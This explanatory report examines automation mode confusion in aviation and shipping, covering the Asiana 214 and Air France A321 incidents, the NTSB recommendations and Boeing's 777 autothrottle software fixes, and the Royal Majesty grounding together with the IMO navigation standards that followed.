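The airplane was approaching Paris from Bordeaux in OPEN DES, a mode like an FLCH SPD descent, with the engines at idle and the autopilot holding the speed with pitch. The captain, who was flying, wanted to descend faster but could not use the speedbrakes because of a computer fault. He pulled the thrust levers to idle. The engines were already at idle, so this only disconnected the autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle. The captain knew it had disconnected but later could not remember announcing it, and the copilot did not notice.

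The speed fell only after the airplane reached 4,000 feet, where the autopilot changed from OPEN DES to ALT, a mode that holds altitude. Level flight needed more than idle thrust, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay at 4,000 feet while the airplane slowed down. Both pilots were looking outside for an aircraft the controller had mentioned. The autopilot disconnected 33 seconds after the speed dropped below the selected 220 knots. By then the airplane was flying at 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew could have selected. The captain added thrust two seconds later, and the airplane sank 160 feet before it recovered and landed normally.

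On flight 214 the autopilot was off and the autothrottle was nominally on, while on the A321 the autopilot was on and the autothrust was off. In both cases a pilot pulled the levers to idle because he wanted to descend faster, and the combination of modes left nothing controlling the speed. But the French captain knew that he had disconnected the autothrust, and apparently lost track of what this required of him after leveling off, while his copilot had a false belief about the mode.

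The incident also bears on Asiana's argument that a sound should have alerted its crew to the change in the autothrottle. Disconnecting the A321's autothrust sets off a chime, a caution light and an amber message, and changes the mode display, but the copilot still did not know that the autothrust was off. This shows that a chime does not always make a pilot aware of a change, although one case cannot show that a chime would have failed on flight 214.

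Air France had already identified this trap. After five reports from crews, it published a safety bulletin on February 27, 2012, warning pilots not to fly with the autopilot on and the autothrust off, a combination that Airbus also advised against. The bulletin also mentioned that looking for other traffic could distract a crew from its instruments, which happened near Paris less than five months later.

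The airline was also trying to change how its pilots used the autothrust in general. Their use of it on landing rose from 5 percent in November 2011 to 56 percent a year later, according to the BEA. Leaving the autothrust on avoids the trap even if the pilots have forgotten the bulletin.

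## What was changed, and has the failure recurred?

Air France's warning bulletin did not prevent the incident near Paris. After the Royal Majesty grounded, the NTSB asked for changes to ships' bridges and to the international standards for them. After flight 214, it asked for changes to the airplane as well as better training and warnings.

### Recommendations after flight 214

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations after the Asiana 214 crash. About half concerned firefighting, evacuation slides and injuries. The other thirteen concerned the automation or how the crew used it. Seven of these went to the FAA, four to Asiana and two to Boeing.

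| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Require Boeing to improve 777 training on the autothrottle's modes and wake-up function, and require operators to provide it (two recommendations) | Not established |
| FAA | Require Boeing to demonstrate in training when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection, and require operators to use the demonstration (two recommendations) | Not established |
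| FAA | Convene experts to find the best ways of teaching pilots how automated systems work | Not established, though the FAA issued general guidance on flightpath management in 2022 |
| FAA | Review how the 777 controls airspeed, and use the results to help manufacturers design more intuitive systems | Not established |
| FAA | Have a panel develop requirements for a low-energy alert | The panel reported in 2021, and the FAA still listed its report as open in September 2025 |
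| Asiana | Reinforce procedures for changing autoflight settings, let new instructors practice supervising trainees on airline flights, give guidance on flight directors in visual approaches, and allow more manual flying (four recommendations) | Not established |
| Boeing | State in the 777 manual what the autothrottle does when the autopilot and both flight directors are off | Not established |
| Boeing | Develop a modification to keep its widebodies from getting too slow or too low on energy | Boeing gave the 777's autothrottle more authority |

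The FAA's later rules for the 777 concern its software, and do not show whether pilots received the new training.

The new simulator demonstration addressed a specific gap in what the pilot flying had been taught. Sumwalt writes in Informa Markets that a demonstration of the wake-up function had impressed the pilot during his simulator training. But he had not seen the conditions in which the function would not work. A second demonstration, with the autothrottle in HOLD and the speed falling, would have shown him that his belief about the function was wrong.

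### The vote and Boeing's new software

The NTSB concluded that the wake-up function "may have prevented the accident" if it had been available. Sumwalt wanted the board to recommend that Boeing redesign it, but lost the vote 3 to 1. The board did ask Boeing to modify its widebodies, but Boeing was to base the modification on the work of the low-energy alert panel, which did not report for another seven years.

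Boeing changed the 777 sooner than that. According to Sumwalt, it modified the autothrottle "a few years after" the crash so that it would wake up even in HOLD. The FAA (2022) confirms part of this in a proposed rule, which describes a software update, version 17B, that Boeing developed after the investigation found too little low-speed protection in the 777 fleet. The update expanded the autothrottle's authority and made the low-airspeed alert sound earlier.

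The FAA does not mention HOLD, so the evidence that the autothrottle now activates automatically in that mode comes from Sumwalt's account. He had followed the question closely, but he had also campaigned for the change, and he wrote as head of a university safety center named after Boeing.

Version 17B, which was meant to protect against low speed, also introduced a new fault. During one landing, the autothrottle had changed to IDLE, the mode that brings the thrust levers back for touchdown, when the pilot decided to go around. He pushed the levers well forward, which should have disconnected the autothrottle, but it stayed connected and pulled them back to idle when he let go. The airplane became slow close to the ground. The FAA warned that this could lead to a stall at low altitude.

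This was a software fault more than mode confusion. The pilot was right about what the autothrottle was supposed to do, and he could not have learned otherwise from any manual. The result for him was still much the same as on flight 214, with the engines at idle when he had good reason to expect thrust.

Boeing corrected the fault in version 17C and issued a bulletin for it in July 2021. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) requires that version on most 777 models, including the freighter, but does not cover the 787, on which an FAA test pilot had encountered the problem in 2010. Because version 17C includes the changes in 17B, the directive also made the post-accident protection mandatory for the first time in the US, on April 23, 2024, almost 11 years after the crash. Airlines have until April 2027 to comply.

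Boeing asked the FAA to delete the directive's statement that the 777 fleet had insufficient low-speed protection, arguing that version 17C addressed other problems. The FAA kept the statement because the directive was also the first to require the earlier fix.

The older version of the 777's central computers lacked the memory and computing power to run the new software, so owners of airplanes with that version had to replace the hardware. The FAA estimated that the directive affected 353 US-registered airplanes and that 100 of them might need new computers, at up to $762,500 each for parts. The software alone cost up to $13,395 per airplane. United Airlines and Air Peace, a Nigerian airline, asked for 48 months to comply for airplanes that needed the hardware, but the FAA refused a general extension.

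Until every airplane has the update, two 777s with nearly identical cockpits can respond differently when they become slow in HOLD. A pilot who expects the autothrottle to activate in that situation would be wrong on an airplane with the old software, so the safe assumption on both is that it won't.

### An alert for airplanes that are slow and low

The low-speed alert on flight 214 came too late to help, and the NTSB wanted one suited to approaches. The FAA assigned the task to an industry and government panel in January 2018. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) reports the result.

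The panel defined low energy as a state in which the airspeed, "in combination with altitude and thrust", is too low or becoming too low. At 500 feet, flight 214's airspeed was exactly right, so an alert based only on current airspeed would not have sounded. One that also used the idle thrust and the falling airspeed could have detected the problem.

With an earlier alert, the crew could have added thrust sooner without reacting any faster. The pilot monitoring said "speed" and began adding thrust about 3.5 seconds after the chimes. If the chimes had sounded 10 seconds earlier, the thrust would have started to rise at about 200 feet, more than 17 seconds before impact. This assumes he would have reacted the same way, and as quickly, when the speed was less alarming.

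The panel proposed that new designs have such an alert for normal landings, whether the pilots are flying by hand or with any combination of automation. The system could also increase thrust automatically. The manufacturer would have to show that ordinary pilots had time to notice the alert, understand it and recover "without requiring exceptional skill, alertness or workload".

Pilots often slow down at idle thrust on purpose, and they learn to ignore an alert that sounds too often. The proposal therefore requires tests for false alerts in turbulence and gusts. Under the proposal, an alert is not expected to save an airplane that becomes slow too late to recover.

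The panel agreed unanimously, but the proposal covers only new types and major redesigns submitted after a rule takes effect, so it would not have applied to 777s already flying. No such rule followed quickly, and FAA's *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021), the agency's web entry for the proposal, still listed it as "Open" in September 2025. The same panel had already produced two reports on low-airspeed alerts. It finished the second, on fitting them to existing airplanes, in March 2013, four months before flight 214 crashed. By 2021 the FAA had not issued any further operational requirements as a result of either report.

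The panel also urged the FAA to look at unstable approaches, which can lead to low energy. Some manufacturers already sell systems that warn of these approaches. Such a warning could have prompted the crew of flight 214 to go around at 500 feet.

### Later cases in the air

On August 3, 2016, Emirates flight 521, a Boeing 777-300 with 300 people aboard, tried to go around at Dubai after its wheels had touched the runway. The pilot flying pushed the go-around switch, which normally makes the autothrottle advance the thrust levers. On the 777 this switch does not work after touchdown, so the autothrottle stayed in IDLE. The pilot raised the nose, and the airplane lifted off with its remaining speed. The crew reduced the flaps and retracted the landing gear as they would in a normal go-around.

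The airplane climbed to about 85 feet with its engines at idle, then sank. The crew pushed the thrust levers forward about three seconds before it hit the runway. Everyone aboard survived, but a firefighter died when part of the wing exploded. In its 2020 final report, the United Arab Emirates' accident investigation authority found that the pilots had skipped the thrust check and had not noticed that the autothrottle had failed to respond. It also cited their reliance on the automation and a lack of training in go-arounds with the switch disabled.

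The Emirates crew experienced the same kind of mode confusion as the crew of flight 214. Both crews believed the autothrottle was providing thrust, while the mode display showed otherwise and the levers stayed at idle. But HOLD and flight level change had little to do with the Emirates accident. A pilot who had learned every exception to the wake-up function could still have pushed the go-around switch at Dubai and expected power. An autothrottle that could wake up in HOLD would probably not have helped either, because, according to the 2013 manual, the wake-up function was unavailable below 100 feet on approach.

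Pilots have also reported less serious cases. NASA ASRS's *Speed Control Issues* (2015), a newsletter from the US confidential safety reporting system, includes one from a 777-200 crew. The pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle together to land by hand. He pressed the autothrottle's disconnect button twice, which stopped its warning from sounding. The other pilot did not know the autothrottle was off, and the pilot flying apparently lost track of it.

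At 200 feet, the pilot monitoring saw that the airplane had slowed to its reference speed of 142 knots and asked for power. The airplane lost about five more knots before he began pushing the levers himself, and he called for a go-around between 50 and 100 feet. The wake-up function would not have been expected to help, because its threshold would have been 134 knots if it was again 8 knots below the reference speed.

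The crew's circumstances were much like those of flight 214's crew, including fatigue after a flight of more than 12 hours. But this airplane was still at its reference speed at 200 feet, where flight 214 was already about 10 knots below its own. The pilot monitoring also knew that he had to act on the speed, whatever the autothrottle was doing, and the airplane still had enough energy to go around.

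The newsletter also describes a Boeing 757 whose captain switched off the autothrottle to slow down in turbulence, then gave his seat to a relief pilot without checking that it had come back on. The airplane stalled at 35,000 feet and lost about 6,000 feet before recovering. The relief pilot took over the captain's mistaken belief that the autothrottle was on, much as each officer on the Royal Majesty took over the watch from someone who thought the receiver was working.

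| Event | What the crew expected | What happened | Same kind of problem as flight 214? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates 521, 2016 | The go-around switch would bring thrust | The autothrottle stayed in IDLE | Yes, but with a different mode and trigger |
| 777-200 report, 2015 | The autothrottle was on | A pilot had switched it off | Partly, because the confusion was only over on and off |
| 757 report, 2015 | The autothrottle had come back on | It was still off | Partly, for the same reason |
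| 777 with version 17B | Pushing the levers would disconnect the autothrottle | It pulled them back to idle | No, because the software was faulty |

NASA ASRS calls the reported cases a "more basic" mode error. The cases show that crews still lost track of the autothrottle after 2013, but not how often, because the editors picked a few reports to illustrate a theme. ASRS received 4,392 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2015 alone.

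The mode display remained a concern on the 777 and 787. The FAA's *Autopilot Flight Director System* (May 2022) warned operators that crews could mismanage the mode annunciations when the autopilot flight director system was latched in altitude hold at takeoff. The bulletin was advisory, and altitude hold controls altitude rather than speed, but this is another case of an autoflight system in a mode that does not suit what the pilots are about to do.

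### New standards for ships

In April 1997 the NTSB sent 28 recommendations about the Royal Majesty to nine companies and organizations. It asked the ship's owner to provide formal training, improve watchkeeping and stop running cables where people could damage them. In the most far-reaching recommendations, it asked the US Coast Guard to propose new rules to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for ships.

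The NTSB wanted integrated bridges to have several independent position receivers, compare their positions, and warn the crew when data were invalid or the receivers disagreed. It also wanted manufacturers to analyze possible failures, and an independent authority to inspect each bridge when it was installed and throughout its life. In a letter to the cruise industry, the NTSB added that critical alarms should keep sounding until someone silenced them.

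Much of this later appeared in technical standards and IMO rules:

| Change | What it requires | What it would have done on the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| NMEA 0183 mode indicator, 1998 | Position messages carry a letter for the source, with E for an estimated position | Labeled the positions as dead reckoning, but helped only if the autopilot read the label |
| IMO standard for GPS receivers, 2000 | A receiver without satellites gives a warning and repeats its last known position | Set off the position-fix alarm within about a minute |
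| IMO safety convention, from 2002 | The failure of one part of an integrated bridge sets off an audible and visual alarm for the officer on watch | Told the officer at the console about the failure |
| IMO standard for integrated navigation systems, 2007 | The system checks whether data are valid and compares independent sources where it can | Rejected the invalid positions, or exposed the error by comparison with Loran-C |
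| IMO standard for bridge alerts, 2010 | Bridge equipment presents its alerts together, ranked by urgency | Brought the receiver's warning from the chart room to the officer |

The NTSB did not prompt all of these changes. An IMO standard for integrated bridges was already in preparation when the NTSB wrote its report in 1997, and the NTSB expected the standard to take effect by 1999.

The mode indicator addresses the mismatch between the receiver and the autopilot most directly, but it would not have been enough by itself. Raytheon's receiver already marked its positions as invalid, and the NACOS 25 ignored the mark. An older autopilot could ignore an additional letter in the same way. The 2007 standard is stronger because it also sets requirements for the equipment that receives the data.

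A failure is easier to notice if the receiver repeats its last position, even though a dead-reckoned position is usually closer to the truth. On a ship moving at 19 knots, a frozen position would have been obviously wrong within minutes, while the dead-reckoned one stayed believable for a day and a half.

The IMO's 2007 standard applies mainly to systems installed from 2011, and its 2010 standard mainly to those installed from mid-2014, so a ship can keep older equipment for many years. IMO rules also do not require every ship to have an integrated navigation system, so an officer on a ship with separate instruments may still have to compare them himself.

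The IMO's 2010 amendments to its training convention required watch officers to be competent in bridge resource management, which teaches them to share information, question each other and use all their sources. The NTSB had been asking since 1993 for this training to be compulsory. The training might have encouraged the lookouts to report the red lights to the master, or the chief officer to admit he had not seen the BA buoy. It is harder to say whether it would have stopped the second officer from reporting a buoy he had not seen.

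### Jamming and spoofing

In 2010 the United States shut down Loran-C, the positioning system that could have exposed the Royal Majesty's error. Many ships now compare one satellite receiver with another, which protects against a broken antenna cable but not against interference that affects both receivers.

Jamming, one of the two main kinds of interference, drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and should report this. If it then switches to dead reckoning and the officers keep treating its positions as measured ones, they are making the same mistake as the officers on the Royal Majesty. The standards since 1998 are well suited to preventing this, because the receiver can detect that it has lost the signal.

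Spoofing, by contrast, is a failure of position data, not mode confusion. Someone transmits false signals that resemble those of the satellites, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. The receiver stays in its normal mode, marks the position as valid, and shows a satellite fix on its mode indicator. An officer who believes it is using satellite signals has not mistaken the mode, only the ship's position.

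The Royal Majesty's position-fix alarm would have sounded if a false signal had suddenly shifted the receiver's reported position by several miles, but it might not have sounded if the shift had been gradual.

Two accidents in 2025 led to claims of interference. On May 10 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Maritime analysts blamed false satellite positions because the ship's broadcast track had jumped around before the grounding. On June 17 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in the Gulf of Oman during widespread interference. Tracking data had placed Front Eagle on land in Iran two days earlier, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships.

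Tracking data are good evidence of interference because ships broadcast the positions their own receivers calculate. The data do not show what the officers on watch believed, or whether they were steering by those positions. A track that jumps onto land is also fairly easy to recognize as false. To establish that either accident resembled the Royal Majesty's, an investigator would need to show that the receiver had reported its position as invalid or estimated and that the officers had taken it for a measured one. The reported tracks suggest instead that the positions were false but marked as valid.

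In both cases, an officer has much the same defense, which is to compare the ship's position with radar, visual bearings and the depth of the water, since these do not depend on satellites. In 1997 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to check that passenger ships' watchkeeping included "multiple independent means of position verification". This is more important now that a second electronic receiver may be wrong in the same way.

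### Do better displays and training reduce mode confusion?

Some experimental evidence supports better displays. In a 1999 simulator study by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter, a device on the pilot's wrist vibrated for some mode changes. Pilots noticed more of the unexpected changes, and noticed them faster, than with the visual display alone. A vibration at 11:26:33 might have drawn the attention of flight 214's crew to HOLD while they were busy with the flaps and the target speed, but they would still have needed to know what HOLD meant with the autopilot off.

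Evidence from airline service is much weaker. No one has published rates of mode confusion on the 777 before and after Boeing's software update, or for ships before and after the new standards. The absence of another accident exactly like flight 214 is little evidence of improvement, because the old design had flown millions of times before one happened. Air France's figures show that an airline can change how often its pilots use the autothrust, but they don't measure whether the pilots became less confused about it.

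The NTSB's recommendation that Asiana allow more manual flying has the same limitation. According to Informa Markets, nearly 20 percent of Asiana's 777 landings were automatic, and a simulator instructor called manual flying a "big scare for everybody". The NTSB reasonably expected more practice to help pilots handle a difficult approach, but did not measure how much it would help. Air France was moving in the opposite direction and wanted its pilots to leave the autothrust on more often. Both policies can be right, because manual flying builds the skill to take over, while leaving the autothrust on avoids a combination of modes in which pilots may forget that they need to take over.

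Regulators now give monitoring more weight. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management treats manual flying, the use of automation and monitoring as parts of one task, and recommends that airlines train pilots in all three. NASA ASRS advises pilots who suspect that something is wrong to immediately check airspeed, height, attitude and thrust. These are "not subject to programming or mode errors", so pilots can use them before working out what the automation is doing.

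Despite publicity about the accident, not every pilot learned how HOLD works. Four years after the crash, when the trap was widely known, Sumwalt was riding in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777 and asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up with the thrust at idle and the mode in HOLD. The captain answered incorrectly, though one pilot's answer cannot show how many others would have made the same mistake.
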